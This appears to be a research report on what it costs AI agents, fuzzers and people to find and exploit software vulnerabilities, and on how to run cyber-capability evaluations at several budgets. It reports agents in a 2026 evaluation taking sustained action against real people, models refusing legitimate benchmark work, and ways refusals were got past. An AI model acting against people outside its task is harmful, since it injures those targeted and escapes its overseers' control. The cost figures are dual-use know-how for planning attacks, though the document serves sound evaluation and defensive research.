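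When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced working exploits 181 times and got partway on another 29. They don't give the cost, but even if it was $40,000, ten times that of the original experiment, each working exploit would have cost about $220, roughly a ninth of the $2,000 per exploit with Opus 4.6. A stronger model can be much cheaper per exploit even when every run costs more.

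The 181 successes came from repeated attempts on a set of known flaws, so they aren't 181 separate ways to attack Firefox. The exploits worked in a test version of the JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox, so each is only one part of an attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to combine such parts into complete attacks. Mythos Preview built longer attacks on several browsers, and in some cases researchers worked with it to make them more serious, but Carlini and colleagues don't publish what these attacks cost.

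Mythos Preview picked the 40 flaws it judged most exploitable from a list of 100 known Linux memory flaws reported in 2024 and 2025. It then tried to use each one to gain administrator rights from an ordinary account, combining it with other flaws if necessary. More than half of the attempts succeeded without human help. The one attempt with a published price started from a public bug report, took half a day and cost under $1,000.

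If all 40 attempts had cost $1,000 and 21 had succeeded, each exploit would have cost about $1,900. The actual average may be higher, because researchers choose which examples to write up and the others could have been more expensive. The success rate also depends on letting the model choose which flaws to attempt. It wrote exploits for between 21 and 40 of the 100 flaws on the original list, so someone who needs to exploit one particular flaw has worse odds than the success rate suggests. The two exploits that Anthropic described in detail also need a setting that is off by default and that most well-secured machines disable.

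Attacking a system from outside is usually harder. Mythos Preview found and exploited the FreeBSD flaw after several hours of scanning hundreds of files. At $20 per file, a remote takeover that required scanning 500 files would have cost about $10,000, although FreeBSD lacked two of the usual defences on that code. On Linux, several thousand scans produced no remote exploit. At $20 each, 3,000 scans would have cost $60,000. This suggests that tens of thousands of dollars could not buy a remote Linux exploit with that model and harness. The evidence isn't conclusive, because many of the scans were searches for new flaws, and spending the whole budget on the most promising flaws might have worked.

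A broader test falls between these results. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in OSS-Fuzz projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause. Mythos Preview gained full control of the program's execution in ten fully patched targets, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 never did. The researchers give no price, but at $20 per run, Mythos Preview's runs would have cost about $140,000, or $14,000 for each of the ten targets. These runs may have been much shorter than a search of an OpenBSD file, so the actual cost could be several times lower.

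These exploit results all date from the first half of 2026, and prices have fallen since. At Mythos 5.2's token prices, the Linux exploit would cost less than $320 in tokens and the FFmpeg search about $3,200. The saving could be larger, because a stronger model may need fewer tokens or fewer attempts.

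## Comparing fuzzers, automated reasoning and agents fairly

A symbolic execution tool found bugs for 28 cents each, an agent found WordPress flaws for about $20, and OSS-Fuzz's machines cost about $3,600 for each bug that maintainers fixed. These figures can't be used to rank the three methods, because the first is the cost of finding a crash in a program that few people had tested, and the last is the cost per fixed bug in software that, in many cases, Google had already fuzzed for years.

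### What has to match

A fair comparison starts with choosing the unit of cost, because cost per report and cost per confirmed flaw can differ widely. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of reports that maintainers confirmed ranged from about 5% at curl, a data-transfer tool, in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL, an encryption library. If each report costs $20 to produce, a confirmed flaw costs about $400 at curl's rate and about $21 at wolfSSL's.

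The target can matter even more than the unit. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, gave seven models the same job on 12 components of the Windows kernel. The agents had no source code, only a disassembler and a debugger, and could use 3 million output tokens per component. An automated judge replayed every crash and removed duplicates. GPT-6 Sol found 116 distinct bugs for $4,318, or about $360 per component. Of these, 99 were in the three components that read disk images:

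```
3 disk-image components: 3 × $360 / 99 = $11 per bug
9 other components:      9 × $360 / 17 = $190 per bug
```

This assumes Sol spent the same on every component. The price differed about seventeenfold even though the model, tools and token prices were the same. If two methods are tested on different software, a difference in their results could easily come from the software.

A fair comparison also has to use the same class of flaw and the same oracle for each tool. Fuzzers mostly report crashes, whereas an agent can also report a broken login rule. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) points out that logic bugs need hand-written annotations or custom checks before a machine can detect them, so the total cost should include writing those annotations and checks.

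*Ephyra* (2026) gives an idea of that cost when an agent does the work. Its agent uses property-based testing, which generates inputs and checks that a program obeys a stated rule. One rule was that a rewrite of the standard Unix commands must behave exactly like the GNU originals. The agent found 80 verified bugs in five systems for $330, including $67 to set up the tests and $195 to sort the results. Machine time would add about $26 at $0.04 per core-hour, bringing the total to about $4.45 per bug. These are ordinary bugs, so the figure is weak evidence of what it costs to find a vulnerability.

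A fair cost comparison must include people's time for every method or for none. Counting an hour of checking per candidate raised the cost of each flaw that Revelio's developers confirmed by hand from $21 to $225, so comparing the $21 with a fuzzing figure that includes triage would understate the agent's cost by a factor of about ten.

A fair comparison also requires prices from the same date. At Mythos 5.2's token prices, the tokens that cost $417 to $833 per OpenBSD finding would cost $133 to $267.

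Finally, a fair comparison has to use the same measure for every method, either average or marginal cost per bug. Grok 4.7 found 25 bugs in the Windows test at an average cost of $165 each, but it found only one of them in the last third of its budget. If it spent evenly, that bug cost about $1,370.

### What people cost

The best human baseline comes from *The Industrial Age of Hacking* (Nosco, Marrero and colleagues, 2020). The researchers split 12 volunteers from US Cyber Command into two teams of six. Each team spent four working days searching "depth-first", with everyone on the same two network services, and four days searching "breadth-first", choosing freely from about 1,000 packages and giving up quickly on difficult ones. All the software came from a four-year-old version of OpenWrt, an operating system for routers. Both teams relied heavily on fuzzers, so the results are a baseline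 for people using tools.

The researchers then ran everyone's fuzzing set-ups three times for 24 hours and counted distinct crashes. Breadth-first work produced 23 to 49 per run and depth-first work 2 to 4. They didn't publish hours per bug, but eight-hour days give a rough figure:

```
6 people × 4 days × 8 hours = 192 hours
breadth-first: 192 / 49 to 192 / 23 = 4 to 8 hours per crash
depth-first:   192 / 4  to 192 / 2  = 48 to 96 hours per crash
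```

At $150 an hour, that comes to about $590 to $1,250 per crash for breadth-first work and $7,200 to $14,400 for depth-first work. Machine time for the whole experiment would add only about $740. More than half of the original applicants had less than a year's experience, so experts would probably have been faster. But nobody checked how many crashes were exploitable, and the cost per vulnerability would be higher.

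Bug bounties are a much weaker guide to cost. Kim and colleagues list Microsoft's maximum general awards for Windows as $500 for a crash, $2,000 for leaking information, $5,000 for running code remotely and $8,000 for gaining higher privileges. At those rates, Sol's 116 bugs would be worth $296,500, about 69 times what its tokens cost. That return is unlikely, because these are maximum awards and somebody else may report the same bug first.

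A bounty also doesn't measure what the finder spent. The curl project stopped paying bounties in early 2026 after AI-generated reports overwhelmed it, and *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) says that the number of reports did not fall. According to sources cited in *MobileCybench* (2026), the Internet Bug Bounty paused submissions in March 2026, and the bounty platform HackerOne reported in May that its volume of reports had more than doubled since February.

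### The same flaws, with and without models

The AI Cyber Challenge allows a much closer comparison, because Zhang and colleagues ran a plain fuzzer on the same 63 planted flaws that the teams' systems had to find. The fuzzer had 16 cores per fuzz target for up to six hours, and a flaw counted if any of three runs found it. The last row was calculated by subtraction.

| | C (40 flaws) | Java (23 flaws) | All (63 flaws) |
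|---|---|---|---|
| Found by plain fuzzing | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Found only by the teams' systems | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Fuzzing did badly on Java partly because the programs required highly structured inputs, such as valid XML, and partly because the default seeds were worse. Several of the Java flaws also made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle poorly. Fuzzing's 75% success rate on C overstates its ability, because the organisers had filled some projects, including Wireshark, with flaws that a fuzzer could find so that they could test patching there.

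The 22 flaws may not all have needed a model, because nobody reran the teams' systems with the models switched off, and some teams had also added symbolic execution or better crash detectors. Zhang and colleagues still have good reason to credit the models, because the team Fuzzing Brain used only parallel fuzzing and language models and found several flaws that the plain fuzzer missed. Models could build a valid PDF or get past a text filter, which random changes rarely do.

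However, the system found 15 of the 22 flaws in tasks that showed it a recent code change, which gave it a strong hint about where to look. It found the other seven by searching a whole codebase. The evidence that models beat fuzzing is therefore stronger for reviewing new code than for searching old code.

The seven teams together spent about a thousand times what the plain fuzzer's machine time would cost, though some of that went on patching, so this wasn't a test at equal cost. No published experiment from 2026 seems to give a fuzzer and an agent the same dollar budget on the same software.

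### Letting a model help the fuzzer

Many of the cheapest results come from hybrids, in which a model does a small amount of work and a fuzzer does the rest. *SeedSmith* (2026) uses models to write the fuzzer's seeds. On 59 known bugs, its seeds led to crashes in 16 cases where the default seeds did not within 24 hours. Where both sets of seeds worked, SeedSmith's were slightly faster, but the difference could have been due to chance.

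Seeds cost an average of $5.28 per target on a separate benchmark. At $0.04 per core-hour, that is more than five times the $0.96 cost of a day on one core, though *SeedSmith* calls it negligible beside a 24-hour campaign. A fair test would give the plain fuzzer the same $5.28, which buys another 132 core-hours. If each campaign used one core, the plain fuzzer would then get six and a half times as much fuzzing time in total. Because new bugs arrive slowly as machine time grows, it would probably find some of the 16 bugs but not most.

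A hybrid's cost also depends on when it calls the model. *Enhancing Protocol Fuzzing via LLM-Generated Semantic-Aware Mutators* (2026) describes a fuzzer for network servers that calls GPT-5 once, before fuzzing starts, which cost about $26 in total for 12 servers. ChatAFL, an older hybrid, costs about $12 in model fees for every 24-hour run, so ten runs on a single server would cost about $120.

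*From Documentation to Zero-day Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a similar advantage for PDF readers. Its hybrid cost $61 to $92 depending on the model, while having the same models write every test case cost $76 to $175 and found fewer vulnerabilities. The model also took over a minute to write each test, whereas the hybrid produced 3 to 20 tests per second.

*FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a more ambitious hybrid that found 36 of 40 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge final. The count matches the final's 40 C flaws. If they are the same flaws, the hybrid found six more than plain fuzzing did. Its results on new flaws are better evidence, because its designers already knew how the final had gone. It found 41 new flaws in 19 OSS-Fuzz projects, and maintainers have confirmed 26 of them.

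### One table, few fair comparisons

*Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) reports that an OpenAI search of the Linux kernel found 948 bugs that let a user gain higher privileges, for about $1.2 million in API credits, or about $1,270 per bug. This figure is second-hand, but it belongs in the table because the search was unusually large.

| Method | Cost | Unit | Target | Not included | Fair to compare with |
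|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing (OSS-Fuzz, 2023–2025) | $3,600 | Bug fixed | About 1,000 projects, many heavily fuzzed | Writing targets, triage, fixing | Revelio, with great caution |
| Fuzzing (AI Cyber Challenge) | $10 | Planted flaw | 63 flaws, fuzz targets known | Set-up, choosing targets | Hybrids on the same flaws, for what they find but not for cost |
| Symbolic execution (MergePoint) | $0.28 | Distinct bug | Little-tested Debian programs | All human time | Breadth-first people, roughly |
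| Formal proof (seL4) | $230–$575 | Line of verified code | One small kernel | Upkeep after changes | Nothing else here |
| Hybrids (AI Cyber Challenge, except Lacrosse) | $900–$2,700 | Planted flaw, often with a patch | The same 63 flaws | Two years of development | Each other |
| Agent (Revelio) | $225 | Flaw confirmed by hand | Nine heavily fuzzed projects | Building the tool | OSS-Fuzz, with great caution |
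| Agents (Windows test) | $11–$386 | Distinct crash | 12 kernel components | Virtual machines, judging | Each other |
| Agent (OpenAI's Linux search) | $1,270 | Privilege-escalation bug | Linux kernel | Probably human time | Nothing else here |
| People, breadth-first | $590–$1,250 | Distinct crash | Old router packages | Team leaders, training | MergePoint, roughly |
| People, depth-first | $7,200–$14,400 | Distinct crash | Two network services | Team leaders, training | People, breadth-first |

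MergePoint and the breadth-first teams both counted distinct crashes in a wide range of little-tested programs. Each crash cost MergePoint 28 cents and the teams $590, a gap so large that automation was almost certainly cheaper, even after allowing for the engineers who built MergePoint. Most other pairs differ in at least two important ways. SAGE isn't in the table because Microsoft never published its bug count.

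### "The agent found what the fuzzers missed"

*Revelio* found flaws in nine projects that OSS-Fuzz had fuzzed continuously, including two flaws that were almost ten years old. This is good evidence that agents can find flaws that fuzzers miss. Whether agents are also cheaper, as people often conclude, depends on what the fuzzers' next finding in those projects would have cost, which nobody has published.

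Suppose the agent can find its next flaw for $225. If finding another with the existing fuzz targets would cost $5,000, the agent is far cheaper. But if somebody could write a new fuzz target and find a flaw with it for $100, fuzzing is cheaper, even though the old targets had missed everything the agent found.

The order in which the tools run also biases the result. The first tool removes the flaws it finds easily, so the second gets credit for everything that is left. Microsoft's SAGE had the same advantage because it usually ran last. A fair test would use two copies of the same software, run the agent first on one and the fuzzer first on the other, and record what each tool adds.

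Revelio's $300 would have bought 7,500 core-hours of fuzzing, or about 35 days on one core for each project. After years of fuzzing, another 35 days would probably have found very little in unchanged code, so the agent was probably cheaper on these projects. On a project that nobody had fuzzed before, a fuzzer might have found much more for the same $300.

### Do agents face diminishing returns?

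A fuzzing curve counts the distinct bugs found in one program, and each new bug takes exponentially more machine time to find. Plots of agents' success against their token budgets usually show the share of tasks completed in a set, where each task has one known goal. Their shape depends on which tasks the evaluators chose, and they can't rise above 100%. The two kinds of curve can look similar, but that doesn't establish that agents will face the same diminishing returns as fuzzers.

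When Yang and colleagues raised the budget tenfold, the models they tested still failed seven of the ten hardest business-logic tasks. This shows that those seven flaws were hard for those models, but not how many other flaws the models would have found in the same applications for the same money.

The Windows test is more useful here because it counts distinct bugs in fixed targets. The last column assumes that the money spent on each model was spread evenly.

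| Model | First million tokens per target | Second million | Third million | Cost per bug in the third million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 | 22 | 43 | $33 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18 | 6 | 1 | $1,370 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 | 7 | 2 | $35 |

Grok and DeepSeek clearly ran into diminishing returns, but Sol didn't. In its last million tokens per target, Grok also submitted 12 reports that yielded one new bug. Checking them at an hour each would have cost $1,800. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) describes a similar problem with agents that test web applications. On one application, false findings kept piling up after real ones had begun to level off, although on another both grew steadily.

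Tripling a budget is less than two doublings, far too short a range to establish a logarithmic law. *PROBE* (2026) covers a wider range. It measured the share of maintainer-fixed bugs that an agent could also find. Raising GPT-5.6 Luna's reasoning effort increased its cost from $8 to $131 and the share it found from 5.3% to 17.3%, or about three percentage points per doubling of cost. The first 5.3 points cost about $1.50 each and the rest about $10 each. This looks more like the fuzzing curve, but most settings were run only once, and the score excludes real bugs that maintainers hadn't fixed.

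The mathematics of repeated runs also suggests that returns will eventually diminish. If the same agent runs repeatedly on the same program and the runs share no information, each bug has a fixed chance of being found in each run, so the formula for black-box fuzzing applies to agents too. But those chances change with the tools. With 2 million tokens per target, Sol found an average of 70 bugs using the disassembler Ghidra, 85 using IDA Pro and 87 using Binary Ninja. Those differences could be random, but removing the disassembler altogether cut the count to 23. A stronger model could also raise the chances, much as a new fuzz target does for a fuzzer.

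Public records don't yet show agents running out of flaws to find. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of published vulnerabilities in 2026 was 2.3 times that of 2025 and still rising in October. Where they could date the code, severe flaws at least ten years old were turning up 6 to 11 times as often. AI's part in this is unclear, because fewer than 3% of the records name an AI system as the finder. Earlier research found no clear depletion of flaws in mature software generally, but it did find a decline in OpenBSD after years of audits.

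### Is discovery becoming a commodity?

Vlcek, in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, argues that AI has not made vulnerability discovery a commodity. He writes for AISLE, which sells AI-driven discovery, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion. His main evidence is the price of exploits. Brokers' top price was $1.5 million in 2016 and $2.5 million in 2019, and is now $7 million to $9 million for an exploit that takes over a modern smartphone without any action by its owner. If AI had made discovery a commodity, he argues, more supply should have pushed these prices down.

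Vlcek accepts that finding shallow flaws has become cheap, but thinks the valuable flaws are those that only one party knows about. Anyone who gives a public model a simple prompt gets the same findings, so those soon lose their value, while flaws that only one tool can find become worth more.

The broker prices are weak evidence for this. They are for complete, exclusive attacks on some of the best-defended products in the world, so they could rise because phones are harder to exploit or because buyers have more money, even while individual flaws get cheaper to find. They also provide very little information about ordinary software. The ability to find flaws is spreading quickly. Lbath and colleagues estimate that open-weight models matched the first fully autonomous discovery systems after about ten months.

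Vlcek's claim that different tools find different flaws has better support. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) describes an agent that found a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine closely related to one that Google's Big Sleep agent had already reported. In the Windows test, 110 of the models' findings still worked on a build released nine months later. For 77 of them, another model had already examined the same function without reporting a bug. A defender who has run one agent may therefore get more from running a different one than from running the first again.

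## Running an evaluation at several budgets

An agent's success depends partly on how much the tester lets it spend. A test with a single limit gives only one point on the capability curve, which plots success against budget. Testers don't need a separate run for each budget, because one long run also shows what would have happened if they had stopped it earlier.

### Drawing the curve from long runs

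Each task needs an automatic check for success, and the tasks should range from ones that current models solve reliably to ones that none of them can solve. If the tasks are too easy, every recent model scores close to 100% and the curve doesn't show how the models differ. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports this problem with its suite of narrow cyber tasks, which each test a specific skill. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a low limit of 2.5 million tokens.

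The tester then sets one limit, well above what a successful run is likely to need, and records the tokens used and dollars spent at every step. McFadyen and colleagues used limits of 5 to 30 million tokens on most of their benchmarks. For cyber tasks, they reused AISI results with limits of 50 and 100 million tokens. Runs that long exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once, so their harness replaced older history with a summary whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens.

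Recording why each run ended is also useful. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, 34.5% of the runs in which the model got no feedback used up all their tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark, only 7.9% did, and the rest stopped because the model kept submitting the same answer. A higher token limit could plausibly help on TerminalBench but probably not on SWE-Bench Pro.

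McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times under each condition. The prompt, settings and model version should stay the same across repeats, because an average over two versions may not describe the performance of either. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version that AISI tested later completed it in 6 of 10 and also finished a second network that no model had finished before.

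Each point on the curve is then a simple count:

```
success at budget b = runs that succeeded after spending b or less / all runs
```

A single run can be scored at several budgets. If the agent succeeds after spending $7, the run counts as a failure at $5 and a success at $10. This method is valid only if the agent doesn't know its limit, because an agent that knew it had $5 might work differently. Kassianik and colleagues didn't tell their agents about the budget.

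Evaluators should plot the curve against dollars as well as tokens, because token prices differ widely between models. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight. A plot against tokens alone would show all three runs at the same budget.

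Long cyber runs also need a sealed, closely monitored environment. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents with internet access took sustained action against real people during a test in 2026. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI restricted internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of this work.

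### Expected cost per success

Once every run has a recorded cost, the tester can divide the total by the number of successes to get the expected cost per success. For repeated attempts at one task, this equals the average cost of a run divided by the success rate. In one of Irregular's tests, a model had to exploit the incorrect use of a cryptographic scheme. It succeeded in 1.7% of runs, at an average of $3.81 per run:

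```
$3.81 / 0.017 = $224
```

The successful runs cost only $2.87 on average because the model stopped when it reached the goal. Like the $50 figure for OpenBSD, this average excludes failed runs.

$224 is an average, and an unlucky attacker could spend much more. As with a fuzzer's inputs, the chance that n runs all fail is (1 − p)^n, where p is the success rate. A 95% chance of at least one success requires this to fall to 5%:

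```
0.983^n = 0.05
n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.983) = 175 runs
175 × $3.81 = $667
```

An attacker with $224 can pay for about 59 runs, which give a 64% chance of success. Half of all attackers would succeed within 41 runs, or about $156. When the success rate per run is low, a 95% chance of at least one success requires a budget of about three times the expected cost.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines the same measure and states its assumption that attempts are independent. Each attempt must also have the same chance of success. These assumptions are reasonable for repeated runs of one model version on one task if the tester resets the environment between runs, but not for a live target whose owner fixes the flaw after the first attempt.

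A success rate based on very few successes gives a poor estimate of cost. Irregular's other example, which involved moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, had a success rate of 4.16% at $40.18 per run, for an expected cost of $965. Irregular doesn't give the number of runs, but 4.16% matches one success in 24. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost could be anywhere from $190 to $38,000. Evaluators should report the number of successes along with the cost.

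### Tasks that no run solves

If no run succeeds, the formula divides by zero. Erol and colleagues treat the cost as infinite, which makes sense if the model can't do the task, but a limited number of failures can't establish that. A model with a 1.7% success rate on a task would fail five runs out of five about 92% of the time.

A test with no successes can still give a lower limit on the cost. Suppose n runs all fail. The highest success rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time satisfies:

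```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p ≈ 3 / n
```

This is known as the rule of three, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. If each run costs c and the total spent is S = n × c, then at 95% confidence:

```
expected cost per success ≥ c / (3 / n) = S / 3
```

A team that spends $10,000 on a task without a success can say that the expected cost is probably above about $3,300. A team that gives up after $2 can say only that it is probably above 67 cents. The same rule can set the budget for a planned test. To rule out an expected cost below $1,000, a team should be prepared to spend $3,000 on that task. Any threshold that depends on cost will need this kind of calculation.

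The rule of three is cautious for small numbers of runs. After five failures at $10 each, it gives a lower limit of $17 on the expected cost of a success, while the exact formula gives $22. Five runs per task are enough to draw a curve for a whole benchmark, but because both limits are low, they give little information about any single unsolved task. A sensible compromise is to run every task five times and then spend most of the remaining money on the unsolved tasks that matter most.

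Spending on different tasks can't be added together. If a team spends $50 on each of 20 unsolved tasks, the limit is about $17 for each task, even though the total is $1,000. The limit also doesn't apply to a better harness or a higher budget per run, since either could change the chance of success.

### When to give up on a run

The cost per success is high when the budget limit is so low that almost every run stops too early, but it can also be high under a very high limit because runs that have gone wrong continue to incur costs. AISI, working with Irregular, found that the cost per success on difficult tasks fell as the limit rose and then began to climb again.

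The table shows how this dip arises, using invented results for 100 runs on one task. For simplicity, each success happens just as the run reaches one of the limits shown.

| Limit per run | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success | Chance of success with $50 in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | $100 | $100 | 39% |
| $2 | 5 | $199 | $40 | 72% |
| $5 | 20 | $484 | $24 | 89% |
| $10 | 30 | $884 | $29 | 83% |
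| $20 | 33 | $1,584 | $48 | 69% |
| $50 | 35 | $3,594 | $103 | 35% |

The last column of the $20 row assumes two full runs and a third stopped at $10. Success is cheapest with a $5 limit, at $24 each. Raising the limit from $5 to $10 produces ten more successes for another $400, or $40 each, so new $5 runs would be a better use of the money. An evaluator who used only the $50 limit would report a cost of $103 per success, more than four times what a sensible attacker would pay.

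Irregular's network task may be a real example of a lower spending limit reducing the expected cost per success. The average run cost $40.18, but the average successful run cost $7.15. If there was one success in 24 runs, stopping every run at $7.15 would have cut the expected cost per success from $965 to about $172. But nobody could have known that limit beforehand, and a single success is weak evidence for choosing it.

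AISI suggests using the dip in cost per success to find a limit that measures capability without overspending. It is safer to test well beyond the dip, because evaluators have to pay for some longer runs to see that the cost has started to rise, and those runs may also solve tasks that short ones never do. The evaluator can then report the highest success rate measured and, separately, the lowest cost per success. Picking the lowest of several noisy figures slightly underestimates the cost, so with enough data it's better to choose the limit using half the runs and measure the cost on the other half.

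The last column of the table comes from the same results. If a share p(b) of runs succeed by budget b, then k separate runs at that budget succeed at least once with probability:

```
1 − (1 − p(b))^k
```

For the same $50, ten $5 runs give an 89% chance of success, while one $50 run gives 35% and fifty $1 runs give 39%. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment on packing shapes into a small space. Kimi K2.7 had a total of 100 million tokens, and splitting them across three separate sessions gave the best results. On the paper's rating scale, three sessions would beat one long session about 82% of the time and ten short sessions about 89%.

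Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent may commit early to one approach and find it harder to abandon as its history grows. The same could easily happen in a search for vulnerabilities, but their tasks rewarded gradual improvement, whereas an exploit usually either works or doesn't.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones on five benchmarks, none of them about security. Splitting the budget raised the average success rate on TerminalBench from 65.7% to 72.0%, but only when the total budget was at least 5 to 10 million tokens. Newer models generally gained less from splitting, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench with ten runs than with one. Evaluators therefore have to measure the best split again for each new model.

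### What higher limits revealed

AISI has published the most detailed evidence on token limits for cyber tasks. Runs at its 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. They solved the 8% of tasks that needed more than 10 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so small improvements on hard tasks can require very large increases in budget.

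AISI later found that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. That many tokens would cost about $26 at the rate AISI paid for Opus 4.6, roughly $85 per 100 million. An evaluator who split 100 million tokens into ten equal runs would have seen no complete attack, since each run would have had only 10 million.

Higher token limits also affect estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI summarises a model's ability with a time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. It also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. If horizons doubled every eight months at the lower limit, they would double every five months at the higher one.

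The 14-hour figure is less certain than the general finding. In May 2026, AISI said the longest task in its suite was 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more. It also said that without the 2.5-million-token limit, the newest models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. The 14-hour figure therefore probably relies on extrapolating beyond the longest task.

AISI had kept the low limit so that it could compare new models with old ones. Long runs provide the result at 2.5 million tokens as well as at 50 million, so an evaluator can use one set of runs both to extend an old trend and to measure what the newest model can do.

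McFadyen and colleagues offer a test of whether a limit was high enough. They take the increase in the success rate over the last doubling of the budget and convert it to percentage points per tenfold increase:

```
growth at the limit = (success at limit − success at half the limit) / log10(2)
```

If success rises from 60% at 25 million tokens to 63% at 50 million, growth is 3 / log10(2), or about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Growth below 1 point is classed as weak. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still above that threshold at 50 million tokens, so their scores at that budget are lower limits on what they can do.

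Interpreting a flat curve also requires knowing how far the model got. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both levelled off before 100 million tokens, but Sonnet stalled early in the attack while Mythos Preview was completing most of it.

By December 2026, AISI had needed to build a harder network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over this network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

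Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a success rate of at least 78% at 95% confidence. The expected cost per success is therefore at most about 1.3 times the average cost of a run. But the $50 figure is for the fastest run, so the average run probably cost more. A setup error also gave the model a head start, and no security team was defending the network.

### Cybench at 80 cents and $2.10

Between May and July 2026, Kassianik and colleagues applied the same approach to Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges. They gave each model three attempts at each of 39 challenges and limited most models to $2.10 per attempt. DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, solved 86.4%. When the researchers replayed the records of the same runs with a $0.80 limit, the score fell to 76.1%.

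The gain from a larger budget varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 percentage points from spending above $0.80 in one run of the benchmark, while GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 because it had already solved most of its challenges for less. DeepSeek v4 Pro appeared to gain nothing, but its original limit was $0.75, so its run included no spending above $0.80 to replay.

The paper's cost per solve is about three times Irregular's measure. The paper seems to divide the cost of all three attempts by the number of challenges solved in an average attempt, since Opus 4.8's bill of $94.58 is more than 39 attempts could cost at $2.10 each. The last column below divides each bill by the number of successes among all 117 attempts, so it averages over easy and hard challenges.

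| Model | Limit | Success rate | Refused attempts | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | 7 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | 0 | $0.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $2.10 | 79.5% | 10 | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | 5 | $1.06 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | 0 | $0.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.10 | 65.8% | 39 | $0.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | 106 | $0.14 |
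| Claude Fable 5 | $2.10 | 0% | 117 | None |

For DeepSeek v4 Flash, the higher limit cost another $18.45 and produced about 12 more successes, or $1.53 each, which is more than four times the average cost per success at the lower limit. The extra spending might still be worthwhile, because the additional successes may come from harder challenges that the model would rarely solve for $0.80, however often it tried.

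### Refusals that look like inability

Sol and Fable 5 came last because they refused to do the work. Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts before using a single tool. Sol refused 106 and solved the other 11. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, the researchers ran Sol again and it scored 87.2%.

The verification may not explain the whole change. The runs were almost two weeks apart, and OpenAI could have changed something else in that time. Terra's score also rose, from 65.8% to 85.5%, but Luna's fell from 79.5% to 72.6%. Still, 87.2% is a much better estimate of Sol's ability than 9.4%.

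Refusals distort costs as well as scores. Sol has the lowest cost per success in the table because a refused attempt costs almost nothing. Fable 5's 117 refusals cost $1.64 in total, so the rule of three gives a lower bound of only about 55 cents on the cost of a success. Without the spending figure, a reader could easily mistake "0 out of 117" for strong evidence that the model can't do the tasks.

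An evaluator should record refusals separately from failed attempts and decide how to treat them based on who the attacker is. For an attacker with an ordinary account, a refusal is an obstacle, though possibly a small one. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals just by trying again, whereas Kassianik and colleagues ended each attempt at the first refusal. An attacker who has downloaded an open-weight model can often remove its tendency to refuse altogether. The best way to measure what a model can do is to have the developer switch off its safeguards, as in the Zero Energy test. A separate test with the safeguards on can then measure how much they add to the attacker's cost.

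### Memorised answers and weak harnesses

Memorised answers cause the opposite error, making a model look more capable and cheaper than it is. Kassianik and colleagues tested for this by giving models a public set of questions about investigating a cyberattack, without any tools or evidence. GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9% of the points and Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%, while Fable 5 earned 14.6%. With tools, Fable 5 scored 88.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%.

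Some of those points may have come from good guesses, so the test can't show exactly how much each model had memorised. The researchers didn't run the same check on Cybench, which is also public. Private tasks are the best protection against memorisation. With public tasks, an evaluator can ask the model for the answer without providing the challenge files. The evaluator should also look closely at any hard task that a model solves for a few cents.

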